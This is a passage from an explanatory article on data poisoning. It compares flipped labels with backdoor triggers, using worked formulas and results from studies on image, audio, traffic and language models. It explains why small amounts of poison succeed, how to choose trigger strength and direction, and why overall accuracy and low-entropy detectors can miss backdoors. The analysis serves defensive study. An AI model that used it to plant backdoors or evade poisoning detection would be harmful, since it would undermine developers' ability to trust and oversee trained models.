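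The counting argument works only if the attacker wants the same text every time. An attacker may want a kind of behaviour, such as writing code with security holes, in which case the output differs from one poisoned sample to the next. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) compared the two cases in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and zero when one token has all of it. The trigger made the output nearly deterministic when the target was a fixed phrase, but entropy fell less when the target was insecure code, because the model still had to write code that suited the request. A detector that looks for long runs of near-certain tokens could easily miss this second kind of backdoor, even when the model is very likely to write insecure code of some sort.

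Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that backdoored models had memorised their poisoned samples better than their clean ones. They had 12 models with the fixed-phrase backdoor generate text without giving them a question, then compared the 6,120 resulting texts with the training data. The training samples that the models reproduced most often and most closely all contained the trigger.

### How quickly models learn poison

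Several years earlier, researchers had seen signs of this unusual confidence in the training loss of image classifiers. A loss near zero means the model gives the sample's label a probability near 100%. Li and colleagues tested nine backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They poisoned 5,000 of the photographs and recorded the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately.

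For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones in the first few passes through the data. For six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes. In a separate comparison of poison shares of 1%, 5% and 10%, this loss fell faster the more poison there was. Li and colleagues explain that a backdoor is easier to learn than ordinary classification. The trigger always goes with the same label, while photographs of dogs, for example, vary a great deal. As in the worked example, thousands of poisoned images push the same few weights in one direction, while the pushes from clean images are less consistent.

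Low loss is still an unreliable sign of poison. Some poisoned images had a high loss, which the averages concealed, and after about 20 passes many clean images had a low loss too. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss at that stage, only 26% were poisoned, compared with 10% expected from a random choice. On a set of traffic signs the figure was 89%. The defence therefore altered training to keep the loss on clean images from falling too low, and all the images it then picked out in this test were poisoned.

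*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, later confirmed that models usually learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, especially with a higher poison share or a stronger trigger. But in some runs with the simple kind of trigger from the original *BadNets* paper, the loss fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, and the attack still reached a high success rate. So a model can become confident in the attacker's label without learning it unusually fast. *BackdoorBench* also found that poisoned samples produced much larger gradients than clean ones, especially early in training, and suggests that their updates point in more similar directions because they share one target label.

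How well low loss identifies poisoned samples also depends on the data. In *MADE* (2024), which studies classifiers of graphs (networks of linked points), selecting samples by low loss alone found only 37% to 39% of the poisoned ones. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) found that most of the samples with the lowest loss in its image experiments were poisoned, but that some clean samples had an equally low loss by the end of training. This is expected given the shrinking push, since a clean sample that the model has learned well also ends up with a probability close to 100%.

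## When do flipped labels move the decision boundary?

In the worked example above, nine poisoned samples moved a message across the decision boundary because they shared a feature that no clean message had. Samples with flipped labels have no such feature. A fraudulent message labelled "benign" looks just like the fraudulent messages correctly labelled "malicious", so the result depends largely on how many of these messages carry each label.

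### Counting the labels

Suppose the training set contains n correctly labelled fraudulent messages, and an attacker adds k similar ones labelled "benign". If the filter cannot tell the two groups apart, it has to give all these messages the same probability p of being benign. As before, each flipped sample pushes the score for "benign" up with a strength of 1 − p. Each correct sample pushes it down with a strength of p, so the two sides balance when k(1 − p) = np, which gives:

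p = k / (n + k)

The filter's confidence in the wrong label therefore equals the share of wrong labels among similar samples. With 1,000 correct samples, the numbers are:

| Flipped samples k | Confidence in "benign" | Confidence in "malicious" | Label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 99% | malicious |
| 250 | 20% | 80% | malicious |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | undecided |
| 9,000 | 90% | 10% | benign |

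The model predicts the correct label until the flipped samples outnumber the correct ones, but its confidence in that label falls from the first flip, which can matter long before the label changes. If the operator blocks a message only when its probability of being malicious is at least 0.9, 112 flipped samples are enough to let the fraudulent messages through, even though the filter still rates them as more likely malicious than benign. If the operator instead delivers a message only when its probability of being benign is at least 0.9, the attacker needs 9,000 flipped samples.

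An attacker who can change existing labels needs fewer poisoned samples than one who can only add mislabelled ones, because each flip also removes a correct sample. Relabelling 500 of the 1,000 messages produces a tie, which would take 1,000 mislabelled messages if the attacker could only add them.

### Networks that memorise wrong labels

The formula assumes that the model averages over similar samples. A large network can instead memorise each training label, including the wrong ones, and then flipped labels cause errors even when they are a minority.

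Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained an image network on 50,000 photographs labelled only "animal" or "object", with about 30% of the cats relabelled as objects. They continued training until the network reproduced every training label. It then classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, whereas a model that averaged the labels would have called all cats animals, with 70% confidence. The network made few extra mistakes on other animals, although no label identified the cats.

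A nearest-neighbour classifier, which is simpler than a network, shows how this can happen. It gives each new input the label of the most similar training sample. If 30% of the training cats have the wrong label, about 30% of new cats will have a mislabelled nearest neighbour. Nakkiran and Bansal proved a version of their claim for this classifier and suspect that networks rely on similar samples in a comparable way.

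With 250 flipped messages against 1,000 correct ones, a filter of this kind would pass about a fifth of new fraudulent messages, while one that averaged the labels would pass none. The experiments recorded only which labels the networks chose, so they don't show how confident the networks were in their wrong answers.

### Random flips

Wrong labels do much less harm when they are spread evenly over many classes. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The best network still recognised 91% of new digits.

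This is possible because the right digit is still the most common label, even though 89% of all labels are wrong. There are ten digits, so about ten of the 100 random labels are right by chance. With the original correct label, that makes about 11 right labels out of 101, compared with about 10 for each of the nine wrong digits. A network whose probabilities matched these frequencies would still choose the right digit, but with almost no confidence, giving it a probability of only about 11%.

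Such a narrow lead is visible only in a large dataset. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each was accompanied by 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each was accompanied by 50. Accuracy also depended on the type of model. With 100 random labels per correct one, the simplest network, a perceptron, got only 40% of digits right. Random flips also hurt simple models in Khan and Abusaqer's comparison of flipping with backdoors, where flipping 20% of labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 7 percentage points.

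The networks in these digit experiments evidently did not memorise the wrong labels. In most cases they could not have, because the same image appeared many times with different labels. But accuracy was essentially the same when each random label had its own image, so repetition does not fully explain this. Nakkiran and Bansal deliberately trained until no training errors were left, which probably explains much of the difference between their results and these.

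Rolnick and colleagues also tried favouring one wrong digit over the others, with 20 noisy labels per correct one. Accuracy hardly changed until the favoured digit was almost as common as the right one. They did not study attackers, who have no reason to spread their flips across several digits. If an attacker relabels every flipped "7" as "1", slightly more than one flip per correct label makes "1" the more common label.

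### Flips chosen to do harm

Early research on deliberate label flips concentrated on support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible, and only the samples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine its position. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, made a preliminary study of how malicious labels affect SVMs. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, asked which labels an attacker should flip to do the most damage when the number of flips is limited.

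Flipping the labels closest to the boundary raises the error rate much less than choosing flips by optimisation. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) compared several strategies on 500 samples from each of five datasets. With 20% of the labels flipped, its four optimised strategies pushed the error rate to almost 50%, about what random guessing between two labels would give. Random flips, flips nearest the boundary and flips farthest from it hardly reached 30%.

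Flips far from the boundary worked fairly well against SVMs with a straight boundary, presumably because one distant group of samples can tilt the whole line. They did little against curved boundaries, which can bend around such a group. The optimised strategies were designed to find flips that reinforced one another. Finding the best combination takes too much computation, so the researchers used approximations. They also assumed an attacker who knew the model and all its training data. Real attackers usually know less, so these error rates are closer to a worst case than to what a typical attack would achieve.

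An attacker who can also alter the input needs even fewer samples. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, trained SVMs to tell two handwritten digits apart from 100 images, then added a single mislabelled image whose pixels they had adjusted to cause as many errors as possible. In the runs they show, the error rate rose from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than after a single random flip. A straight boundary depends on where the samples lie as well as how many have each label, so one badly placed sample can change predictions for many others.

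### Flips aimed at a subgroup

An attacker can also concentrate the flips on a small group of similar inputs, where few samples contradict them. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues divided datasets into about 100 clusters of similar samples and added mislabelled samples from one cluster at a time. The table shows the rise in the attacked cluster's error rate, in percentage points, averaged over the five worst-affected clusters. The small and large image models classified photographs, and the two review models judged whether film reviews were positive.

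| Flipped samples added, relative to cluster size | Share of wrong labels, k/(n+k) | Small image model | Large image model | Review model, partly retrained | Review model, fully retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 33% | 16.3 | 29.4 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Equal | 50% | 32.7 | 61.6 | 2.9 | 12.9 |
| Double | 67% | 48.0 | 62.7 | 6.1 | 30.3 |

If the models had averaged over each cluster, the first row would be close to zero and the last close to 100. The large image model's results are closer to what memorising the labels would produce, with error rates that roughly match the share of wrong labels. The review models were affected much less. Perhaps the flipped reviews resembled many reviews outside their cluster, whose labels also contradicted the flipped ones. The table covers only the worst-affected clusters, so it overstates the damage to a typical one.

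When the flipped samples matched the cluster in number, average accuracy outside the cluster fell by no more than 1.4 points in any of the four models. The larger models were generally more vulnerable, and Jagielski and colleagues suggest this is because larger models learn boundaries more specific to each subgroup.

They also prove a limit for learners that judge each subgroup only by its own samples. If N training samples come from s subgroups, the smallest subgroup has at most N/s of them. An attacker who adds the same number of samples to that subgroup with the opposite label leaves the learner no basis for choosing between the two labels. With 10,000 messages in 100 subgroups, 100 flipped messages are enough. No such learner can prevent the attack, but people can still detect it by testing the model on a varied set of correctly labelled samples.

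In one test in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), randomly chosen label flips within a small subgroup cut an SVM's accuracy on that subgroup to 2.8%, and an optimised attack with the same number of samples cut it to 0%. Flipping became gradually less effective against larger subgroups, and was much less effective against the whole population.

### 48 flipped trucks

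A rare class is an easy target for the same reason a small subgroup is. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small network to recognise six kinds of vehicle from about 9,600 sound recordings made at junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the dataset, as cars. Over three training runs, the poisoned networks classified 95.7% of new truck recordings as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

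The training set contained only about 182 trucks, so the 48 flips changed 26% of the truck labels. By the simple formula, a network that averaged the labels would still recognise trucks, with 74% confidence. A network that memorised its labels would misclassify about a quarter of the trucks. Both predictions are far from 95.7%.

The formula may fail here because it leaves out the real cars. Suppose a region of the input space holds a trucks and c cars that the network cannot tell apart, and the attacker relabels a fraction f of the trucks. The region then has a(1 − f) truck labels and c + af car labels, so "car" wins if:

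c > a(1 − 2f)

With 182 trucks and f = 0.264, "car" becomes the majority label if the region holds at least 87 similar-sounding cars. Without the attack, it would take more than 182. If the region holds between 87 and 181 cars, about 1.5% to 3% of all cars in the training set, the 48 flips change the network's answer for every truck in the region. Overall accuracy might hardly fall, because the network would now correctly classify the cars it used to call trucks.

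This explanation is plausible, but the published results cannot confirm it, because Dahme does not report how many trucks the clean network recognised. The clean attack success rate of about 0% means only that the network almost never mistook trucks for cars, and it might have mistaken them for buses. If the clean network had recognised nearly all trucks, the attack should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, unless other classes improved or chance differences between training runs hid the drop. A network that always predicted "car" would have an overall accuracy of about 84%.

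The larger attacks in the same study raise further doubts. The study reports flipping 192 truck labels in one of them, but the training set had only about 182 trucks, and the success rate was no higher than with 48 flips. A control run that removed 48 trucks instead of relabelling them would show how much of the effect came from the wrong labels rather than from having fewer trucks to learn from.

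### Why overall accuracy hides the damage

Dahme also gives a general reason why overall accuracy is a poor alarm. If a class makes up a share β of the test data, overall accuracy is:

β × (accuracy on that class) + (1 − β) × (accuracy on the rest)

If an attack lowers accuracy on only one class, accuracy on that class can fall by at most 100 percentage points, so overall accuracy can fall by at most β, the class's share of the data. For trucks, that is 2.7 points. For a kind of fraud that makes up 0.1% of messages, it is 0.1 points, which would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between training runs.

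The bound does not cover damage to other classes, and it limits only what this one measure can reveal. A developer who measured accuracy separately for each class would see a fall of up to 100 percentage points in the attacked class, if the test labels are correct. But label audits cannot always concentrate on one class, because the label-only attack examined in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* spread its flips over several.

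### A sudden failure in a quantum classifier

In another experiment, flipping labels had no measurable effect up to a certain number and a large effect beyond it. In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026) trained a small quantum circuit with 24 adjustable parameters, simulated on an ordinary computer, to label network traffic as benign or as part of an attack that floods a service with requests. Of the 2,000 training records, 1,134 were attacks, and the researchers relabelled some of these as benign.

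| Attack labels flipped | Share of attack labels | Attacks classified as benign | Average accuracy over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 5% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| 113 | 10% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| 170 | 15% | 38.7% | 76.4% |

The third column comes from the run that scored highest on validation data, which also contained flipped labels. Without poison, the five runs averaged 85.5%, so the first two rows show no measurable loss.

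The simple formula predicts a change when 50% of the labels are flipped, far more than the 15% flipped here. Counting benign records in the same region, as with the cars, lowers that threshold but still doesn't explain the result. A region would change sides at 15% only if it held more than 70 benign records for every 100 attacks, and at 10% only if it held more than 80. For 38.7% of attacks to be lost at 15% but none at 10%, about 440 attack records would have to share their regions with at least 300 benign ones. The classifier with 10% flipped labels would then have raised false alarms on about 35% of benign traffic, but its actual false-alarm rate was 5.1%.

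Ajmal and colleagues conclude that once the share of flipped labels passes some point between 10% and 15%, the wrong labels drive every training run to the same poor solution. Even without poison, accuracy ended near either 92% or 75%, depending on the random starting values of the parameters. The clean average of 85.5% implies that about two of the five clean runs ended near 75%. With 170 flips, all five ended near 76%. If each run had a 40% chance of ending there anyway, all five would do so only about 1% of the time, so the flips probably had an effect.

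But training sometimes reached a solution of similar accuracy without any flips, so the poison may have made an existing failure more likely rather than created a new one. Testing this would require knowing how many attacks the less accurate clean runs missed, which the study does not report. The type of loss may also have contributed. The classifier used hinge loss, the usual loss for SVMs, and *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a proof that models trained with it are not robust even to uniformly random label flips. The experiment used one small dataset and five runs per setting, so it does not establish 15% as a threshold for other classifiers.

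### The lethal dose conjecture

These experiments measure how much poison particular models withstand. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit that applies to any defence. Suppose the most efficient learner possible needs at least n clean samples to classify an input accurately. They conjecture that with N training samples, some of them poisoned, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned samples, where the constant does not depend on N or n.

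Intuitively, a learner has to see roughly n samples to learn a task. If N/n of the N training samples are poisoned, a random selection of n contains one poisoned sample on average, so the learner can no longer count on a clean selection. For a task that needs 100 samples, the limit is on the order of 100 poisoned samples in a training set of 10,000, and 10,000 in a set of a million. For a harder task that needs 1,000 samples, the limits fall to about 10 and 1,000.

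Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three simplified kinds of task, but it remains unproved for others. In one of the three, there are m different inputs, and knowing the label of one reveals nothing about the others, so a learner can only memorise. It needs on the order of m samples, and with a training set of N samples, the limit on poisoned samples is on the order of N/m. The training set contains about N/m copies of each input, so an attacker who adds that many wrong labels for one input produces a tie between correct and flipped labels. In another task, each class forms a round cloud of points, and the learner needs more samples when an input lies almost as close to a second cloud as to its own. Fewer poisoned samples are therefore enough to change the prediction for an input near the decision boundary.

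It also helps explain why rare classes are fragile. If a learner needs 20 truck recordings to recognise trucks, and trucks make up 2.7% of the data, it needs about 740 recordings in total. Dahme's training set had roughly 6,700, so the limit is on the order of nine poisoned samples, though the unknown constant could change this considerably.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that needing less data makes a learner more robust. Researchers used a defence that splits the training set into many parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote, so that a poisoned sample can affect only one vote. Training on artificially varied copies of the images gave the same accuracy with about half as much data on CIFAR-10, and with a quarter to a third as much on a set of traffic signs. The researchers could therefore use more and smaller parts, which roughly doubled the number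 of poisoned samples that the vote was guaranteed to withstand on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on the traffic signs.

The conjecture describes the best possible defence against an attacker who knows how the clean data are distributed and can both add and remove samples. Ordinary training has no such defence and may fail with much less poison. An attacker who can only add samples, or who knows little about the data, may need more poison.

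## Why does a backdoor need so little poison?

Flipped labels compete with every correctly labelled sample that resembles them. A backdoor avoids most of this competition because the attacker chooses a trigger that ordinary messages almost never contain. The training set then has almost no correctly labelled messages with the trigger to teach the filter that such messages are malicious.

The earlier worked example can show how much contradicting samples would matter. There, N poisoned messages share a trigger with weight w, and without it the filter would give them log-odds of −4 for "benign". Suppose now that n clean malicious messages happen to contain the trigger too and have the correct label. Each of them pushes w down with a strength of σ(w − 4), so the forces balance when:

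N · σ(4 − w) = n · σ(w − 4) + w

With 50 poisoned messages, solving this equation gives:

| Contradicting samples n | Confidence in "benign" when the trigger is present |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 50 | 46% |
| 500 | 9% |

With 500 contradicting samples, the filter's output almost exactly matches the share of wrong labels, 50 out of 550, as it does with flipped labels. A backdoor attacker is normally in the situation shown in the first row.

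Clean accuracy stays high because the weight w affects only messages that contain the trigger, so the filter can fit the poison without changing its other answers. With flipped labels, it could do this only by memorising individual samples.

### A classifier and a trigger detector in one network

In their 2017 paper, Gu and colleagues explained backdoors with two networks side by side. One classifies the image as usual, and the other only detects the trigger. A final layer outputs the first network's answer unless the second detects a trigger, in which case it outputs the attacker's answer. In practice, the developer fixes the architecture, so an attacker cannot add a second network. Instead, training on poisoned samples finds weights that let a single network do both jobs.

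They also retrained a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones. The retrained network still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the image. The Swedish training images presumably contained no trigger, so little in the retraining would have removed the network's trigger detector.

The attacker in that work was a company that trained the model for a customer and could change the training procedure at will. Later the same year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that a much weaker attacker could succeed, one who could only add a few samples and knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. This attacker wanted a face recognition system, of the kind that unlocks doors, to mistake other people for a chosen employee.

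The training set had about 600,000 images. When the trigger was a pattern that could appear on any face, such as a particular pair of reading glasses, around 50 poisoned samples (about 0.008% of the set) gave an attack success rate above 90%. When the attacker only wanted the system to misidentify one particular image and close variations of it, five samples were enough. A pattern takes more samples, probably because the network has to learn to respond to the pattern and ignore the face behind it.

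Chen and colleagues contrast these numbers with earlier research, which mostly assumed that the attacker controlled a large part of the training data, for example 20%. Much of that research studied attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy, often on simpler models, so the contrast reflects the attacker's goal as well as the method.

### Flipped labels and backdoors on the same data

Khan and Abusaqer compared the two attacks directly. They used 8,000 training images of handwritten digits and another 8,000 of clothing, with three kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. For label flipping, they gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. For the backdoor, they put a small white square in the corner of the chosen images and gave them all the same label. The table shows the loss of clean accuracy in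 percentage points and the backdoor's success rate.

| Data and model | Accuracy lost, 20% flipped | Accuracy lost, 20% backdoored | Attack success, 5% backdoored | Attack success, 20% backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 7.05 | 0.25 | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Digits, linear SVM | 4.95 | 1.15 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Digits, random forest | 0.75 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 5.00 | 0.95 | 96.7% | 98.7% |
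| Clothing, linear SVM | 6.00 | 3.30 | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Clothing, random forest | 0.20 | 0.10 | 99.2% | 100% |

Flipping a fifth of the labels hardly affected the random forest, yet the backdoor worked on it at least as well as on logistic regression. Voting among trees averages out wrong labels that have nothing in common, but not the effect of a white square that always appears with the same label. Robustness to label noise is therefore a poor guide to robustness to backdoors.

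The experiment does not show how little poison a backdoor needs. The smallest dose tested was 400 images, and larger doses barely raised the success rate, so the attack probably needed far fewer. Each result comes from a single run. The table also compares a targeted attack with an untargeted one, because the flips were random. Flips concentrated on one small group of images would have done much more damage within that group.

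Nassiri and colleagues needed only ten backdoored records among 2,000 to fool their two models of network traffic. When they instead flipped 10% of the labels, both models stayed above 99% accuracy. At 20%, one model still reached 98.9%, while the other fell to 88.2%.

Their main trigger set a few measurements to ten standard deviations above the average, a value that almost no clean record would have. The choice of measurements made little difference, as every choice they tried gave a success rate of at least 91.7%. In a third attack, they used unaltered, correctly labelled records that lay close to the opposite class. These records did no systematic harm even when they made up 20% of the examples.

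### How strong the trigger has to be

A faint trigger is harder for people to notice but also harder for a model to learn. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) works out how faint a trigger can be when the attacker has little poison.

In this model, the inputs form two equally large classes, each a cloud of points around its own average. The attacker takes a share π of one class, moves each of these points a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the other class's label. The direction is the trigger and α is its strength. Because the classes are equally large, the poisoned points make up π/2 of the whole training set. The attacker later adds the trigger to new inputs at the same strength α.

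First consider a linear classifier, which scores inputs by a weighted sum, as the message filter does. The poisoned points make up a share π of their class and lie a distance α out along the trigger direction, so training tilts the weights in that direction by an amount proportional to πα. A new input with the trigger also lies α further out in that direction. Its score therefore changes by an amount proportional to πα × α, or πα². To keep the success rate the same with less poison, the attacker has to keep πα² constant, which means:

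α ∝ π^(−1/2)

A neural network can also learn new features during training. Seddik and Seddik represent this with one extra unit that measures how far an input lies along a direction and squares the result. Without poison, training gives this unit a weight of zero, because it doesn't help to tell the classes apart. With poison, its weight is proportional to πα². An input with the trigger makes the unit respond with a value of about α², so the score changes in proportion to πα² × α², or πα⁴. The attacker now has to keep πα⁴ constant, which gives:

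α ∝ π^(−1/4)

Squaring helps the attacker because it separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. An input ten times as far out along the trigger direction gets a response a hundred times as large. With a hundredth of the poison, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against a linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times as strong against a model that learns features.

For rare poison, the success rate has the same form in both cases:

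success rate = Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · G/(G + 4))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and S measures how far apart the classes are, so clean accuracy is Φ(S). G is 2πα²T² for the linear classifier and πα⁴T⁴ with feature learning, where T converts the trigger's strength into units of the clean data's spread. With S = 1.5, clean accuracy is 93%. If π is 0.01%, a 90% success rate requires a trigger of about 250 standard deviations against the linear classifier, but about 19 with feature learning. In both cases the success rate cannot exceed 98.5%, because some inputs lie too deep in their own class for the trigger to move them out.

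The derivation fixes the extra unit's direction so that the unit responds to the trigger as strongly as possible. The researchers tested this idealisation by training the direction as well, and the learned direction had between 64% and 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger. The advantage depends on this learning, because a unit with a fixed random direction would have almost no overlap with the trigger when the inputs have many dimensions.

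They also trained both models on 10,000 artificial points, using different amounts of poison and trigger strengths:

| π and α | πα² | Success, linear | πα⁴ | Success, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 3 | 0.09 | 14% | 0.81 | 30% |
| 2%, 3 | 0.18 | 21% | 1.62 | 47% |
| 1%, 5 | 0.25 | 33% | 6.25 | 70% |
| 5%, 3 | 0.45 | 43% | 4.05 | 67% |
| 2%, 5 | 0.50 | 52% | 12.5 | 84% |
| 5%, 5 | 1.25 | 74% | 31.3 | 92% |

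The linear classifier's success rate rises with πα² in every row. With feature learning, the third row is slightly above the fourth, which fits πα⁴ but not πα². These results agree with the theory, although the data match its assumptions. The difference looks more dramatic on digits, where the success rate at π = 1% and α = 1 was 97% with feature learning and 15% for the linear model. But clean accuracy also differed, at 97% and 85% respectively. In the theory both models have the same clean accuracy, so these two must have differed in more than their ability to detect the trigger.

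### Why overall accuracy does not move

Seddik and Seddik prove that clean accuracy is unchanged to first order in π, the amount of poison. If a small π doubles, any loss of accuracy roughly quadruples, so the loss is close to zero when π is very small.

The poison makes the attacker's label slightly more common in the training data, so the model leans slightly towards that label on every input. It makes more mistakes on clean inputs from the class the attacker took the points from, and fewer on clean inputs from the other class. Overall accuracy is the average over the two classes, so to first order these changes cancel.

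However, accuracy within each class does change. With S = 1.5 and π = 1%, the formulas give a loss of about 0.28 percentage points in one class and an equal gain in the other. A developer who measured accuracy by class could in principle detect this, but would need a very large test set to distinguish it from chance.

### Does this explain constant poison counts?

In experiments with language models, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stayed nearly constant as the training data grew. Seddik and Seddik present their result as the theoretical counterpart of this finding, but their formulas support a weaker claim.

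If the poison count stays fixed while the clean data grows 20-fold, the poison share π falls by a factor of about 20. To keep the same success rate, the attacker then needs a stronger trigger even with feature learning, by a factor of 20^(1/4), or about 2.1. Without feature learning, the factor is 20^(1/2), or about 4.5.

If the attacker keeps the same trigger, feature learning does not help. With α fixed, G is proportional to π with or without feature learning, so 20 times more clean data divides G by 20. For S = 1.5, a success rate of 90% would fall to about 16% either way.

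The count could still look constant if the trigger were much stronger than necessary. With feature learning, a trigger three times as strong as the one needed for 90% success would succeed 98.4% of the time at first and 97.1% after the 20-fold increase. An experimenter could easily miss that difference. The share would still matter, but the experiments would not have reached the range where it has a noticeable effect.

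A deeper problem is that the theory assumes unlimited training data, so its formulas can include only the share of poisoned samples, not their number. In the message filter example, the result depended on the number alone. The difference comes from the clean data. No clean message contained any part of the filter's trigger, so adding more clean messages left the trigger's weight unchanged. In the theory's clouds of points, every clean input lies some distance along the trigger direction by chance. A weight in that direction adds noise to the scores of clean inputs, and the more clean inputs there are, the more strongly training keeps that weight small. A rare string is probably closer to the message filter's case, because most documents don't contain it.

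### When a stronger trigger backfires

An attacker may be able to make the trigger stronger in the training data than in use. For example, a poisoned image can contain any pattern, while a sticker on a real stop sign has to stay small. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the trigger's strength fixed at test time and varied it only in training. They found that as training strength increases, the attack success rate rises, peaks and then falls.

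The message filter shows why. Suppose the trigger has the value a in the 50 poisoned training messages, but always has the value 1 in the messages the attacker sends later. The poisoned messages then have log-odds of aw − 4, and the balance of forces becomes:

50 · a · σ(4 − aw) = w

| Training strength a | Weight w | Confidence in "benign" on the training poison | Confidence in "benign" at test strength 1 |
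|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 2% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 10.1 | 19% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 6.0 | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 96% | 41% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 99% | 13% |

At a strength of 0.05, the trigger is so faint that the poisoned messages barely change its weight. At a strength of 4, a small weight is enough to make the filter almost certain about the poisoned messages, which then have little further effect on the weight, like any well-fitted samples. That small weight has little effect when the attacker later uses a weaker trigger. The attack works worst in the last row, where the filter is most confident about the poisoned training messages.

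Flynn and colleagues prove this for a broad family of linear classifiers, on data with about as many features as training samples. With squared loss, the average learned weight along the trigger direction is, to a close approximation:

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

A, B and C do not depend on α. The weight grows in proportion to α when the trigger is weak, is largest when α² = B/C, and shrinks in proportion to 1/α when the trigger is very strong. For logistic regression, it eventually shrinks a little more slowly, in proportion to (log α)/α at most.

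The formula also shows that this result is consistent with Seddik and Seddik's. If the test trigger is as strong as the training trigger, its effect on the score is α × h(α), or Aα² / (B + Cα²), which rises with α until it levels off. When poison is rare, A and C are both roughly proportional to the poison share, so the effect depends on the share times α², as in the law for linear classifiers.

If the training trigger is strong, more poison can also reduce the weight the model learns for it. That weight must be large enough to outweigh the signs of a poisoned input's true class. With more poison, the model relies less on those signs, so a smaller weight is enough. The smaller weight does not necessarily make the attack less successful, because the model's reduced reliance on those signs also helps the attacker.

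The model's accuracy on clean inputs rises as the training trigger gets stronger. At a strength of zero, the poisoned samples are clean inputs with flipped labels, which contradict the correct labels in the rest of the data. As the trigger gets stronger, the model can separate the poisoned data from the clean data, and in the limit of a very strong trigger it learns the same weights as if it had trained on the clean data alone.

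To see whether deep networks behave the same way, the researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to tell airplanes from cars. They used about 9,600 photographs from CIFAR-10, with 5% poison, and averaged the results over 25 runs. The trigger was a patch of four pixels in a corner. In testing, its strength was 0.5, which changed each colour value in the patch by about 14% of the full range. In training, its strength went up to three times that. As training strength increased, clean accuracy again rose, while attack success again peaked and then fell. This supports the explanation beyond linear models, though only for one network and one pair of classes.

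### The best direction for a trigger

The direction of the trigger matters as well as its strength. Photographs differ a lot in overall brightness but much less in fine patterns of neighbouring pixels. If a trigger changes something that already varies a lot, many clean images look partly triggered but have the correct label, so they weakly contradict the poisoned ones. Flynn and colleagues prove for squared loss that the most effective trigger of a given strength lies in the direction in which the clean data vary least. When they tried 20 directions on ResNet-18, from very low to very high variance, the attack again worked best in the low-variance ones.

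The formulas of Seddik and Seddik lead to the same conclusion. The required strength is proportional to 1/T, and T is largest in directions where the clean data vary least, so triggers in those directions need the least strength. The paper states that high-variance directions need less strength, but this doesn't follow from its definition of T. Its image experiments used the direction with the highest variance, which requires the most strength according to the formulas.

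Both papers derive their main laws for a trigger that is unrelated to the difference between the two classes. Flynn and colleagues argue that this is the normal case, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, and a small patch in a corner has little to do with what makes an airplane look different from a car. Seddik and Seddik also give exact formulas for other directions. A strong enough trigger that points towards the attacker's class changes the prediction even when the training data contain no poison, so its success is not evidence of a backdoor.

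## Is it the number of poisoned samples or their share that counts?

Until recently, most research on language models measured an attack by the share of training data that was poisoned. Pretraining experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, regardless of the dataset's size. This is reasonable if clean data counteracts the poison, as it does with flipped labels. The lethal dose conjecture also puts the limit on tolerable poison at a fixed share of the training set for a given task.

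The assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data makes large models look safe, because developers train them on more text. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, poisoning 0.1% of the data would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below. But if 250 documents are enough whatever the model's size, extra clean text gives no protection. It may help the attacker, since a larger collection has more places to plant a document.

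### 250 documents at every model size

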